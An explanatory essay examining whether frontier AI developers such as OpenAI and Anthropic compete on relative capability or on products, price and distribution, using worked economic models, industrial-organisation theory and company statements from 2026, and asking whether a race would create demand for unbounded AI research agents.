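# Do frontier AI companies compete on relative capability or on products and revenue?

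## The dispute and the terms it needs

Frontier AI companies are those that build the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given date. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, are the best-known firms that do little else. Observers disagree about whether these companies are in a race in which only being ahead of rivals counts, or are ordinary technology firms that compete on cost, distribution, product fit and sales to businesses.

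The news of autumn 2026 was consistent with competition on both capability and products and revenue. On 22 September OpenAI and Anthropic released cheaper models within hours of each other. Nolan (2026), in *What AI slowdown?*, described this as a battle for increasingly cost-conscious business customers. OpenAI later told investors that its enterprise revenue had doubled in a quarter, helped by discounts meant to undercut Anthropic, as Mint reported in November. Over the same months both companies were working to automate AI research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a 6 September post, sets March 2028 as the target for an automated AI researcher. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, counts Anthropic among several companies focusing on "recursive self-improvement", the idea of an AI system that improves itself with little or no human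 help.

Which description is right matters for more than business strategy, because a race that nobody can finish might push companies toward AI systems that do research indefinitely.

### The companies and what they sell

A frontier model is one whose general capability is at or near the best available at a given date. In *How will OpenAI compete?* (February 2026), the technology analyst Evans counted about half a dozen organisations with competitive frontier models. Besides OpenAI and Anthropic, the large American developers are Google, Meta and SpaceXAI. Google and Meta can pay for AI out of their advertising businesses, whereas Anthropic earns substantially all of its revenue from AI tools, according to its share prospectus as quoted in Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai publish open-weight models, whose trained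 parameters anyone can download and run.

The companies sell their models in three main forms, one of which is consumer subscriptions. According to Mint, ChatGPT has 1.2 billion weekly users, and almost 100 million of them pay $8 a month or more. OpenAI also shows advertisements to people who do not pay, and this business had reached an annualised revenue of $1 billion by August 2026. Annualised revenue, or run rate, is the revenue of a recent short period scaled up to a year, so it is not the same as revenue booked.

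Software developers and businesses pay for model access by the token, a chunk of about three-quarters of a word. Their programs send text to a model and receive text back. Prices vary widely by model. Woolf (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%*, lists Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 at $5 per million tokens sent and $25 per million received in late July 2026. OpenAI's small model GPT-5.6 Luna cost $0.20 and $1.20 a week later. Much of this money pays for inference, which means running a trained model for users, as distinct from training it or experimenting.

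The third form is the agent, a system that uses a model to work through a task over many steps, such as writing a program, running it and fixing what fails. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are agents for programmers, and both companies now offer agents for other office work. Customers often pay for agents by the token too. The software developer Lasn, citing a breakdown of Anthropic's prospectus in *Anthropic Has No Moat*, puts the pay-as-you-go share of the company's revenue at 79% for the first nine months of 2026.

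### Two kinds of competition, two kinds of agent

Relative capability is how good a company's best model is compared with its rivals' best models. One example comes from MirrorCode, a set of test tasks that take hours or days. Mint reported that OpenAI's leading model, released in October 2026, scored below the best model Anthropic had offered in July. These scores rank the two companies on those tasks but don't show whether either model is good enough for a given customer's work.

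In positional competition, the payoff depends on rank rather than absolute achievement. Suppose that each quarter a bank tests every model on the bank's own code and gives all its programming work to the winner. If two developers both improve by ten points, each has the same chance of winning the contract as before, but both have paid for the research. If *c* is the capability of a developer's best model and *r* is that of its strongest rival, the payoff in purely positional competition depends only on *c* − *r*.

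Product competition is competition on price, distribution, reliability, integration and sales among models that buyers consider good enough. For example, Anthropic treats individual users as a route to business customers. Its prospectus calls them a "powerful top-of-funnel engine" because people try Claude on their own and then press for it at work. The New Republic's *Anthropic's Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* compares this to how Dropbox, Slack and Zoom used free versions to find business customers.

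The two cases are separated by the sufficiency level *s*, the capability above which a buyer will not pay more for a better model. While a model's capability *c* is below *s*, improving it earns the developer more. Once several developers have passed *s*, that buyer chooses among their models on other features. Rivals still matter in product competition, since a competitor can always charge less, but a developer whose model has passed *s* can reasonably decide that it is good enough and spend its next dollar on something else.

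The level of capability needed differs by buyer and task. A model that summarises customer emails well may fail at building an application from scratch. Investors in OpenAI and Anthropic told Mint that they expect long tasks to matter more to these companies as businesses move simpler work to less capable models. A market can therefore be positional for harder tasks and an ordinary product market for simpler ones.

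A research agent is an AI system that carries out AI research or engineering tasks over many steps. A bounded research agent stops at a stated target, budget or scope. For example, it might be told to cut the running time of a training program by 10%, spending no more than $5,000 on computing, and then report. An agent with such a target is satisficing, which means it accepts the first option that meets a set standard instead of searching for the best.

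An unbounded research agent is told to improve a measure as far as possible, and no result counts as enough. If it were told to make a program as fast as possible, with no limit on time or money, it would have a reason to continue after every success. An agent told to "get the best score you can in 24 hours" is bounded by the time limit, even though the goal sounds unlimited.

### The positional argument

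Laid out in steps, the argument from the race to the agents runs as follows.

1. A frontier developer's payoff depends on its relative capability.
2. Rank has no level that is enough, because a rival can pass any level a developer reaches.
3. Automating AI research is the way to keep rank.
4. Automating research for that purpose requires agents with unbounded goals.

The conclusion is that competition among frontier developers creates demand for unbounded research agents. Each premise needs its own support, and the conclusion does not follow if one of them is missing.

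Anthropic comes close to stating premise 1 in its prospectus. Lasn, quoting the prospectus second-hand, cites a strategy that "prioritizes model capability as a principal source of differentiation". The company also warned investors that its safety measures could slow its capability gains "relative to competitors that do not adopt similar constraints", according to Yeni Şafak. Anthropic doesn't claim in either passage that only rank matters, as the strongest version of the premise requires. The payoff can include investment and the recruitment of researchers as well as sales.

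Premise 2 is largely a matter of definition, except that a developer could stop if its lead became so large that nobody could close it. In February 2026, Evans, who doubts that capability decides this market, saw no known mechanism that would give one company such a lead. He adds that Microsoft, Google, Apple and Meta enjoyed winner-takes-all effects and still never believed they had won. Intel had a technology lead and lost it. So a skeptic about the race can grant that leaders rarely feel safe, and a company may keep striving for that reason even when its customers are content.

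The companies' own words are again the best starting point for premise 3. Anthropic told prospective shareholders that the computing it devotes to internal use of Claude is "further strengthening our leadership position", as quoted in Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's core business plan as "closing the loop", with Claude improving Claude, and reports that the company claims it will otherwise lose to its rivals. In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the goal of an automated researcher the "core thrust of our research program", according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*.

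*When AI Builds AI*, a January 2026 workshop report by Toner, Beers and colleagues, records that some observers expect full automation of AI research, while others expect a "mundane extension" of existing software. If the second group is right, every developer would soon have similar tools, so the tools would not keep any of them ahead for long.

Premise 4 has the least support in the companies' statements. OpenAI's post on its research agents contains nothing like it, and the passage from Anthropic's prospectus is about speed and leadership and doesn't mention how the company sets its agents' goals. Outsiders sometimes connect the race with greater autonomy. David Hsu, a Wharton professor, told CBS News in *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that Anthropic is asking investors to fund "a race to more autonomous AI". But autonomy is different from having an unbounded goal, and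 the difference matters for one of the two main objections.

### Two separate denials

Skeptics of the race deny premise 1, and Evans gives the fullest version of their argument. He argues that the leading models have roughly equivalent capabilities and overtake one another every few weeks, and that most users cannot tell them apart. When products are this similar, competition tends to shift to brand and distribution. His example is Claude, which regularly topped the benchmarks but had close to zero consumer awareness. For business customers, Aaron Levie, chief executive of the cloud-storage company Box, told Mint that the right product experiences and sales efforts could matter even more than the best models. Ara Kharazian, lead economist at the expense-management company Ramp, told Nolan that optimistic investors assume better models will cost more, although prices in technology markets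 have traditionally fallen as products improved.

A defender of premise 1 can accept much of this, because companies in a close race would also overtake each other often. The disagreement is over whether a few weeks or months in the lead bring in enough customers, money or research progress to decide a company's fortunes.

Even someone who is convinced that the companies are racing can deny the other disputed premise, premise 4. A company with unlimited ambition may still give each agent a limited job. Its staff set a target, the agent meets it or runs out of budget, and the staff choose the next target. Each agent's goal then has a stopping point, even though the company never stops improving its models. OpenAI describes its current system in such terms, as one that carries out "well-defined research tasks under human direction", and adds that people still set its research priorities and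 decide whether to scale, pause or deploy systems.

Greater autonomy would not by itself refute this denial. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that Anthropic rates its research work on a scale from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, where an AI system would find a problem, solve it and deploy the solution without a human. The scale measures how much people take part, so an AL5 system could still have a spending cap and a target at which it stops, and a closely supervised agent could have an open-ended goal. A defender of premise 4 therefore has to show that stopping points put a company at a disadvantage in the race. Perhaps writing and checking each target takes time that a less careful rival would save, or perhaps researchers cannot know in advance which result would be worth stopping at.

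### What each view predicts

Market evidence bears mainly on premise 1, and two more terms help describe what to look for. The frontier premium is how much more buyers pay for the best model than for one some months behind. Multi-homing is using several suppliers' models at the same time.

| Evidence | If relative capability decides | If products and revenue decide |
|---|---|---|
| Prices | The frontier premium stays large; a model loses its premium when a rival passes it | The premium shrinks as more models become good enough; companies discount even their best models |
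| Customers | Buyers move most of their spending to the leader, and move again when the lead changes | Buyers multi-home, send routine work to cheap models and stay where integration and service suit them |
| Releases | Companies time releases to regain the lead and are reluctant to hold a stronger model back | Companies release when cost, reliability and demand are right; cheaper versions matter as much as the strongest |
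| Leaderboards | Companies work hard for first place, and a change in rank moves money | Rankings serve as advertising; small changes in rank barely affect sales |
| Research spending | Spending follows rivals' spending, even when current models sell well | Spending follows expected revenue, and more of it goes to cheaper inference, integration and sales |

Some evidence is consistent with competition on either capability or products. Token prices can fall across the market without changing the frontier premium, so a general price cut is weak evidence until one compares the price of the best model with the prices of models a few months behind. Yeni Şafak reports that Claude Opus 5.5 costs twice as much as Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is the kind of gap to follow over time. Anthropic told investors that it needs a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of new models to remain competitive,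 according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*. Frequent releases like these might serve to defend a company's capability rank or to keep its product line current.

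## How competition for revenue can turn into competition in capability

A company that cares only about revenue will still compete on capability if enough of its customers' spending goes to whichever model is best. If less of it does, the company can go back to competing on price and sales without any change in its goals. The dispute over whether AI companies are racing on capability is therefore partly about their goals and partly about quantities, such as how much spending goes to the best model and how much a better model costs to build.

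### Three reasons to want to be ahead

The most ordinary reason is that buyers pay more for the best model. A software company whose programmers lose an hour each time an agent fails has good reason to pay more for a model that fails less often. An AI developer with this motive wants to rank first only because it brings in revenue, and would settle for second place if that earned more.

Investors and researchers may also reward the developer with the most capable model. An investor who cannot tell which developer will earn the most in ten years may treat having the best model as a sign of future revenue, and a researcher may want to work where the strongest model is. A developer can gain this funding and talent before any customer pays. If investors value a capability lead as a forecast of revenue, they should lose interest in it once revenue figures suggest that another developer will earn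 more. A researcher's wish to work with the best tools doesn't depend on sales in the same way.

Some people also believe that the first developer to automate AI research could pull so far ahead that nobody could catch up, and would then hold enormous economic or political power. A company that believes this would see current revenue mainly as a way to fund its effort to be first.

The contest for recruits comes closest to what the economist Fred Hirsch meant by "positional good", a term he coined in his 1976 book *Social Limits to Growth*. Hirsch contrasted a "material economy", whose output grows with productivity, with a "positional economy" of things that are scarce in some absolute or social sense or that crowding spoils, such as old master paintings, leisure land and leadership jobs. *What is a positional good?* (Tyssedal, 2025) reconstructs the definition Hirsch never quite wrote down,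 in which positional goods are scarce goods whose supply is fixed or nearly fixed, at least in the short or medium term. Access to them therefore depends on a person's position in the distribution of something else, such as income or qualifications. For example, if three attractive jobs go to the three best-qualified applicants and every applicant studies for two more years, there are still only three jobs. Hirsch described this wasted effort with the line "If everyone stands on tiptoe, no one sees better" (quoted in Drissen, *A Losing Game*).

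First place in a ranking is a positional good because only one company can hold it. Experienced AI researchers are probably close to a positional good over a year or two. But total spending on AI can grow for years, so two rivals can both earn more. Revenue becomes positional only to the extent that customers allocate their spending by rank.

Hirsch called positional competition a zero-sum game, in which winners gain exactly what losers lose. Drissen objects that positional competition, as philosophers now use the term, is rarely zero-sum. Drissen prefers "win-lose", meaning that one party can gain only by making another worse off, but the amounts need not match. Tyssedal adds that such contests tend to be negative-sum, since the competitors could do better by coordinating. Two AI developers can end up in such a contest even when neither cares about rank for its own sake.

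### A worked example

Suppose two equal companies split a market worth 100 a year. Each receives 50 as long as their models are equally good. If one model is better, a share *f* of all spending goes to the company that has it, and the two companies split the rest evenly. Each company can pay 20 for a research step that improves its model by one level, and both decide at the same time whether to do so. Serving customers costs nothing.

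If one company takes the step alone, its revenue rises from 50 to 100*f* + 50(1 − *f*), or 50 + 50*f*. If its rival has taken the step, the company receives 50 − 50*f* by standing still and 50 by taking the step too. Either way, the step adds 50*f* to the company's revenue. The step costs 20, so both companies take it when 50*f* exceeds 20, that is, when *f* exceeds 0.4.

| Profit after research costs | *f* = 1 | *f* = 0.2 |
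|---|---|---|
| Neither steps | 50 each | 50 each |
| One steps | 80 for that company, 0 for its rival | 40 each |
| Both step | 30 each | 30 each |

At *f* = 1, each company does better by stepping, but if both step, each ends with 30 instead of the 50 it would have had if neither did. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. After both have spent the money, their models are equal again and they face the same choice at the next level. No level of capability is ever enough for either company, even though both want only profit. Customers benefit because they get better models for the same 100, so the research is wasted only from the companies' point of view.

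At *f* = 0.2, a step gains 10 and costs 20, so neither company takes it. A company that took it anyway would have the better model and 60% of the market but would earn less than before. It would do better to spend the 20 on a sales team or cheaper inference, as the skeptics of the race expect.

The share *f* has to count spending rather than users. Suppose 90 of 100 customers are content with either model and pay 0.5 each, while the other 10 have difficult work, always choose the better model and pay 5.5 each. Those 10 customers bring in 55 of the 100 in revenue, so *f* is 0.55 and both companies step. Even if Evans is right that most users cannot tell the leading models apart, the companies may still have to race for the customers who can. Fewer than a tenth of ChatGPT's weekly users pay for it, so counting users could be badly misleading.

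*f* includes only spending that would move with the lead, so an observer can't infer it from the leader's market share either. A company could have 60% of sales in a market where *f* is 0.2. If its customers like its sales staff and would stay even if a rival overtook it, *f* is zero. Serving costs also raise the threshold for *f*. If half of revenue goes to inference, the step gains 25*f* instead of 50*f*, and the threshold doubles to 0.8.

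A sufficiency level lowers *f* because buyers stop following the better model once both models are good enough for their work. Suppose *f* starts at 1 and each round of improvement satisfies buyers who spend 30 of the 100. After one round *f* is 0.7, and after two it is 0.4. Another step would then only recover its cost, so the race stops without any agreement between the companies.

Competition in capability may not stop if better models also bring in new work. Suppose that whenever buyers who spend 30 find their model good enough, new buyers arrive and spend 30 on tasks that models couldn't do before. The market grows to 130 and then to 160, and *f* falls to about 0.77 and then 0.63. But 100 of spending still follows the better model, so a step still gains 50. Much of the disagreement about premise 1, the claim that a developer's payoff depends on relative capability, is about whether buyers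 become satisfied with their model faster than new buyers arrive with harder tasks.

### Why equally good models may earn little

The example holds prices fixed, but real rivals change theirs. When two companies sell the same thing, each can take the other's customers by charging slightly less, so they undercut each other until the price covers only the cost of serving one more customer. Economists name this result after the nineteenth-century mathematician Joseph Bertrand. A company that cares only about profit therefore has a strong reason to offer something different from its rivals, such as a better product.

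*Relaxing Price Competition Through Product Differentiation* (Shaked and Sutton, 1982) models companies that can choose the quality of their products. The companies first decide whether to enter a market, then choose their quality, and finally set prices after seeing what quality the others chose. Price comes last because a company can change it at will, while changing the product takes longer. All buyers agree on which product is better, but richer buyers will pay more for quality. Buyers' incomes are spread evenly between a lowest value *a* and a highest value *b*. The model assumes that production costs nothing.

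With two companies in the market, they choose different qualities and both make a profit, but the better product earns more. When the qualities *u*₁ and *u*₂ are fairly close, with *u*₂ the higher, the revenues are:

- better product: ((2*b* − *a*)/3)² × (*u*₂ − *u*₁)/*u*₂
- lesser product: ((*b* − 2*a*)/3)² × (*u*₂ − *u*₁)/*u*₁

Both expressions contain the gap *u*₂ − *u*₁, so both revenues fall to zero as the products become alike.

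The better product can earn far more than the lesser one. Suppose customers' incomes range from 1 to 3, and the lesser product has a quality of 2 and the better one a quality of 3, on a scale where buying nothing counts as 1. The better product then sells at 0.56 and the lesser one at 0.17. The better product gets 83% of the customers but 94% of the revenue, which is another reason to count spending instead of users. If the leader improves its quality from 3 to 4, its revenue rises by half, from 0.93 to 1.39. The follower's revenue also doubles, from 0.06 to 0.11, because products that are further apart in quality compete less on price.

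This result doesn't fully support either side of the dispute. The leader has a strong commercial reason to keep improving, which supports the idea of a race, but the follower has a reason to stay behind, because matching the leader would start a price war that ruins them both. This changes the worked example, in which a company that catches up wins back half of the spending by buyers who choose the better model. If equal models bring prices down to cost, catching up earns the follower almost nothing from those buyers, so it has to overtake the leader to win their money.

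If a third company enters, the product with the lowest quality sells nothing, because competition between the two better ones pushes their prices so low that even the poorest buyer prefers them. Each company wants to avoid having the worst product, so all three choose the highest quality available, and their prices and profits fall to zero. A third company that foresees this would not enter if entry cost anything. The limit of two comes from the assumption that *b* is between two and four times *a*, and a wider range of incomes leaves room for more companies.

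Half a dozen organisations build competitive frontier models, so the market looks more like the model's crowded version than its two-seller version. The comparison is only rough, because the model assumes that quality is free up to a known maximum and that buyers differ only in what they can afford. Improving a frontier model is expensive, nobody knows where the maximum lies, and AI buyers also differ in what they need. *Natural Oligopolies* (Shaked and Sutton, 1983) offers a more durable finding, that in many markets where buyers agree on which product is better, price competition by itself limits the number of sellers, however low the fixed costs are.

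### Why research spending grows with the market

In the worked example, a larger market makes a race more likely even if customers' tastes stay the same. If *M* is the size of the market and *k* is the cost of a step, the step gains *fM*/2, so it pays when *f* is greater than 2*k*/*M*. With a market of 100 and a cost of 20, the threshold is 0.4. If the market grows to 400 at the same cost, the threshold falls to 0.1. At *f* = 0.2, a step would have lost money in the smaller market, but both companies will now take it.

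The economist John Sutton built a general theory on this kind of effect in *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991). A sunk cost is money a company cannot recover once it is spent. Some sunk costs are much the same for every company, such as the price of the smallest workable factory. Others are endogenous, meaning that companies choose how much to spend to attract buyers. Sutton's main example was advertising, but research that improves a product is also an endogenous sunk cost. Senyuta and Zigic explain that, in Sutton's theory, these costs escalate as the market grows, so the number of companies stays finite even if the market becomes infinitely large. The extra revenue doesn't keep drawing in new companies because the cost of keeping up rises with it.

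The theory depends on how companies produce quality. Berry and Waldfogel explain in *Product Quality and Market Size* that if quality comes from fixed costs, a high-quality company can undercut its rivals on price, and a growing market can remain concentrated. If quality comes from variable costs, which rise with every unit sold, many levels of quality can coexist at different prices.

Improving AI answers can involve both fixed and variable costs. Training is a fixed cost, because a company pays for it once and can then serve any number of customers with the same model. Using more computation on each request can also improve answers, but this is a variable cost that customers can choose whether to pay. If future improvements come mostly from training, Sutton's theory suggests that a few companies will spend ever more. If they come mostly from computation at the time of use, there should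 be more room for cheaper models alongside the best ones.

The theory has reasonable support in other industries. Robinson and Chiang (1996), in *Are Sutton's Predictions Robust?*, compared markets with the two kinds of sunk cost and found support for most of the predictions. In markets where companies could not usefully escalate their spending, the minimum level of concentration was lower and fell faster as the market grew.

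Bakker's *The Decline and Fall of the European Film Industry* applies the theory to a single case. In the 1900s European film companies exported throughout the world and at times supplied half of the American market, but by 1920 their films had virtually disappeared from America. Bakker attributes this to sunk costs that escalated while the American market was growing rapidly, after which eight surviving companies dominated international production and distribution. Like a trained model, a film requires most of its spending before the first customer arrives. Whether or not the European companies wanted first place for its own sake, they lost their market to companies that spent more.

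This escalation still has a limit. If the cost of a step rises from 20 to 80 while the market grows from 100 to 400, the threshold stays at 0.4 and companies at *f* = 0.2 still don't take the step. Sutton's companies escalate because extra quality sells, so they would have no reason to continue once it stopped selling.

### More companies, different tasks and short leads

With more than two companies, the gain from a step depends on how many others take it. If five equal companies each receive 20 of the 100, and those tied for the best model split the share *f* equally, the first to step gains 80*f*, the second 50*f* and the third about 33*f*. At *f* = 0.5 these gains are 40, 25 and 17. Each step costs 20, so two companies step and the other three earn revenue only from customers who don't need the best model. At *f* = 0.3 only one company steps. At *f* = 1 all five may step, and if they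 do, each ends with nothing.

More rivals therefore make it easier for a race to begin, since someone will step as soon as *f* exceeds 0.25, but they also make it less likely that everyone joins. An industry with two companies racing at the top and several cheaper ones behind them is not evidence for or against the positional view, because the example yields this pattern at a moderate *f*.

The example also assumes that customers agree on which model is better. In the standard distinction, as the economist Schmutzler gives it, products are vertically differentiated if everyone prefers the same one at equal prices, and horizontally differentiated if some buyers prefer one and some the other. If one company's model is best at programming and another's is best at writing, each company can keep customers without having the best model overall.

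*Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) examines usage on OpenRouter, a marketplace through which developers use many companies' models. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, customers quickly took it up, but they seem to have switched mainly from the previous Claude Sonnet, not from rivals' models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also remained more used than Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, although it cost more and scored lower on a coding benchmark (60.4%, compared with Gemini's 72.9%), so customers were not all choosing on benchmark score and price alone. Fradkin suggests that benchmarks may miss something that programmers value, or that branding and integration keep customers in place. Only the first explanation would give an AI company a reason to spend more on capability. The data are preliminary, cover three months of early 2025, and come disproportionately from programming and role-playing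 apps. Gemini 2.5 Pro had also only just appeared, at first in a free version with usage limits.

Differences between tasks usually make a step less attractive, because it wins over fewer buyers. Suppose the two companies' market is split into 60 for programming and 40 for writing, and a step still costs 20. A step that improves only programming gains 30 multiplied by the share of programming spending that follows the better model, so it pays only if that share exceeds two-thirds. A step that improves only writing can never earn more than its cost. But if one training run improves both, and half of the spending in each market follows the better model, the step gains 15 from programming and 10 from writing, which together exceed its cost. Broad improvements can therefore be worth racing for even when no single use would justify the expense, which may be one reason developers of general-purpose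 models care so much about overall capability.

Leads between frontier models are often short, and whether they are worth paying for depends on how much the follower spent to catch up. Suppose a rival can copy the step for free after one month. The company that paid for the step then gains at most a twelfth of 50, or about 4, so it would not spend 20 even at *f* = 1. But if the rival caught up by also spending 20, the lead is short because both companies are spending heavily, and a company that stopped would fall behind and lose 50*f* every year.

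Firms may still invest heavily when copying is cheap. *Underinvestment and Market Structure* analyses a game in which firms invest repeatedly and some of what they learn may spill over to others. Without spillovers, or with full patent protection, there can be an equilibrium in which all firms invest little, even though a firm that invested more would gain a persistent advantage. With strong spillovers and weak patents, this equilibrium does not exist. Weaker protection against copying can therefore increase investment, the opposite of the result in the one-month example. The effect of copying on AI research probably depends on whether developers could otherwise have held back together, a possibility the one-month example excludes.

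### Belief in a decisive lead

In all of these models, the reward for being ahead depends on what buyers will pay. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) instead models a race where the prize comes from the technology itself. It assumes that several teams are trying to build the first true AI and that this AI will be extremely powerful.

Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum μ. It then chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with a probability equal to the winner's safety level and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. At *e* = 0, a team values a rival's success as much as its own, and at *e* =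 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

In the simplest version, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that cuts its safety level slightly becomes more likely to win, and winning is worth more to it when enmity is high. But if it would have won anyway, the cut only raises the chance of disaster. For *n* equal teams, these two effects balance at a safety level of μ/(*en*). If that figure exceeds 1, the teams choose total safety.

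With μ = 1 and enmity (*e*) of 1, two teams each choose a safety level of one half, and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, it is 80%. If enmity between two teams falls to 0.5, both choose total safety and the chance of disaster is zero. The risk can be higher when every team can see how capable the others are. The leader's safety level then equals its lead over the runner-up divided by *e*, so the leader chooses less safety in a closer race. For two teams with μ = 1 and *e* = 1, this knowledge raises the chance of disaster from one half to two-thirds.

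The model is a weaker fit for the claim that frontier developers are racing than its subject suggests. It treats capability as a matter of luck that teams cannot buy more of, so it covers how much safety a team gives up for rank but not how much it spends on research. It also leaves out customers and assumes a single race with no second prize. Most importantly, Armstrong and colleagues assume, without arguing for it, that the first AI will be decisive. Someone who expects several companies to have similar systems within months of each other can accept all of the mathematics and still deny that it describes this industry.

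A company may nevertheless act on the belief, and the worked example can include this as one more term. Let *W* be the value the company puts on a decisive lead, and let *p* be the amount by which one step raises its chance of getting that lead, whatever its rival does. The company steps when 50*f* + *pW* is greater than 20. At *f* = 0.2, the gain from customers is 10, so *pW* must be more than 10. If the company values a decisive lead at 10,000, a hundred times the yearly market, it will step if it thinks doing so raises its chance of getting that lead by more than 0.1 percentage points. Evans, who sees no mechanism that would produce such a lead, would put *p* close to zero, and sales figures can't show whether he or the company is right.

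Rewards from investors enter the calculation the same way. If being ahead makes a company's funding worth 12 more each year, the total gain at *f* = 0.2 is 22 and the step is profitable, although revenue from customers alone would not have justified it. Investors can withdraw that reward if sales disappoint, whereas a company that believes in a decisive lead can disregard those sales for as long as it can pay for the next step.

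In either case both companies step and each earns 30, as they would at *f* = 1. Heavy research spending is therefore weak evidence about what customers want, because two companies whose customers are easily satisfied could spend as much as two whose customers always buy the best.

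## The case that products, distribution and cost decide

Skeptics of the capability race argue that frontier models are close substitutes, that rivals match any lead within months, and that for most uses, extra capability stops helping beyond some point. They conclude that lasting advantage comes from distribution, integration and sales. Evans doubts that OpenAI has found anything durable to build on top of its models. The Princeton researchers Narayanan and Kapur are more hopeful. In *Up the Stack*, they expect AI companies to earn lasting profits by selling products and services based on their models.

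A company deciding whether to keep competing for the top-ranked model can shift money from models to products and expect to keep its customers if Narayanan and Kapur are right. If Evans is right, it would find the market for products crowded too.

### Similar models and short leads

Narayanan and Kapur start from Bertrand's result that sellers of identical goods will undercut each other until prices fall to cost. Companies usually avoid such price wars, but the market for inference comes unusually close to the conditions that produce them. At least three companies have stayed at the frontier with models that behave much alike, and hundreds of public benchmarks let customers see how similar they are. The companies have similar costs and can serve customers anywhere. Routing tools make it easy to switch suppliers, and if the leading companies tried to keep prices high, sellers of slightly weaker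 models would undercut them.

By their calculation, selling more would not solve the problem. They cite estimates that investment in AI infrastructure will reach $4 trillion to $8 trillion by the early 2030s. Recovering $4 trillion over five years takes $0.8 trillion of profit a year. At a net margin of 5%, that requires annual revenue of $16 trillion. The higher estimate requires $32 trillion, about a quarter of today's world GDP. But the 5% margin is an assumption, chosen because airlines typically earn 2–4%, and the revenue required depends heavily on it.

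Narayanan and Kapur also looked at six capital-intensive industries, including railroads, electricity and telecoms, and found that the companies that built the infrastructure rarely kept the value it created. Their colleague Mihir Kshirsagar blames regulation for the poor returns in those three industries, which would make them a weaker guide to AI. One exception, the Taiwanese chip manufacturer TSMC, supports the other side of the dispute. It has durable margins because it has a near-monopoly on the most advanced chips, so being the most capable producer can be very profitable if nobody else can match it.

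So skeptics need to show that no AI company will reach a position like TSMC's. Evans names two developments that could prove him wrong. A model that learned continuously from its users would improve as it gained more of them, and a company might pull ahead through data that others lack, such as records of what happens inside businesses. He adds that the other large companies can buy or commission much of that data. Narayanan and Kapur consider a third possibility, an AI system that improves itself so quickly that it leaves all rivals behind, and call it highly implausible.

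The similarity of the leading models is weaker evidence for this case than it seems, because it only covers companies that have kept up. Evans himself notes that, as of February 2026, Meta had dropped off the frontier and Apple, Amazon and Microsoft had failed to reach it. The remaining companies would have similar models whether or not falling behind harms a company. Narayanan and Kapur concede that AI companies are currently on an "upgrade treadmill", reinvesting all their revenue and more in the next model. They expect a commodity market once that spending slows, but they don't claim that a company could safely stop today. They therefore come close to agreeing that a developer's payoff in 2026 depends on relative capability, and mainly dispute how long that will last.

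Some companies can also match a lead more cheaply than others. Semafor's *Microsoft's AI chief on the greatest game of catchup ever played* attributes the free models of Chinese firms such as DeepSeek to distillation, which means training a smaller model on the outputs of a stronger one. Evans puts China about six months behind the frontier. Distillation spares a follower part of the leader's research costs, which makes leading less attractive. However, the follower still needs a leader's model to learn from.

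### Uses that need only so much capability

Most consumers use chatbots lightly, which is evidence that they have a sufficiency level. According to OpenAI, 80% of ChatGPT users sent fewer than 1,000 messages in 2025, an average of under three a day. Evans doubts that a better model would increase use among people who can't think of anything to ask. He compares chatbots to web browsers, which are also little more than an input box and an output box. Browser makers could improve the underlying engine, but their last successful product innovations were tabs and combining search with the address bar.

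OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, accepted part of this point in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*. He said it wasn't clear that people who use chat instead of a search engine benefit directly from more intelligent models.

Low use might also mean that the models are not yet good enough for the tasks people most want to hand over, such as planning and booking a whole trip. OpenAI seems to be acting on this theory. According to Evans, it sells advertising partly to fund access to its most powerful models for people who don't subscribe, in the hope that they will use ChatGPT more. He concedes that this might work.

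For products that act on a user's behalf, the obstacle may be reliability. In August 2024, Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor listed five barriers to consumer AI in *AI companies are pivoting from creating gods to building products. Good*: cost, reliability, privacy, safety and security, and the user interface. In their example, an AI travel agent that books the correct destination 90% of the time can do the task but would still fail commercially. They doubted that the techniques that reach 90% would reach 100%. This is an argument for careful product engineering, but it doesn't show that buyers have all the capability they need. A customer who needs 99% reliability and gets 90% will pay for a better model if it fails less often.

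Cheaper models can sometimes close such a gap by retrying, according to the same post. Suppose a model completes a task 60% of the time, each attempt is independent, and a test shows which attempts worked. At least one of three attempts will then succeed 94% of the time, which beats a single attempt by a model that succeeds 90% of the time. The weaker model is the better buy if each attempt costs less than a third as much. Retrying suits software with good automatic tests, but it is much less useful for a letter to a client, because a person has to read every version.

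How far these points limit competition in capability depends on which customers supply the revenue. An investor in Anthropic told Mint that revenue from agents follows an "extreme power law", with the largest customers supplying an unusually high share of sales. Software engineers at those customers do much of the spending. A few demanding customers like these could keep companies competing on capability, but Mint also reports that many of the heavy users have begun switching to cheaper models, so even they don't always need the most capable one.

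### A billion users or the best model

Skeptics can cite a well-known remark by OpenAI's chief executive. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*, from March 2025, the interviewer asked which would be more valuable in five years, a site with a billion daily users that doesn't have to spend money attracting them or the state-of-the-art model. Altman answered, "The 1-billion user site I think." He compared artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do, to the transistor. He said it would be cheap and spread into everything, but would not set any company apart on its own.

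He narrowed the claim in his next answers. He saw three sources of value: a giant internet company with several popular services, the cheapest and most abundant inference, and the best research and models. Most models would become commodities quickly, he said, "except the very, very leading edge". Someone who believes companies compete on capability could agree, because that exception leaves room for frontier models to command a large premium.

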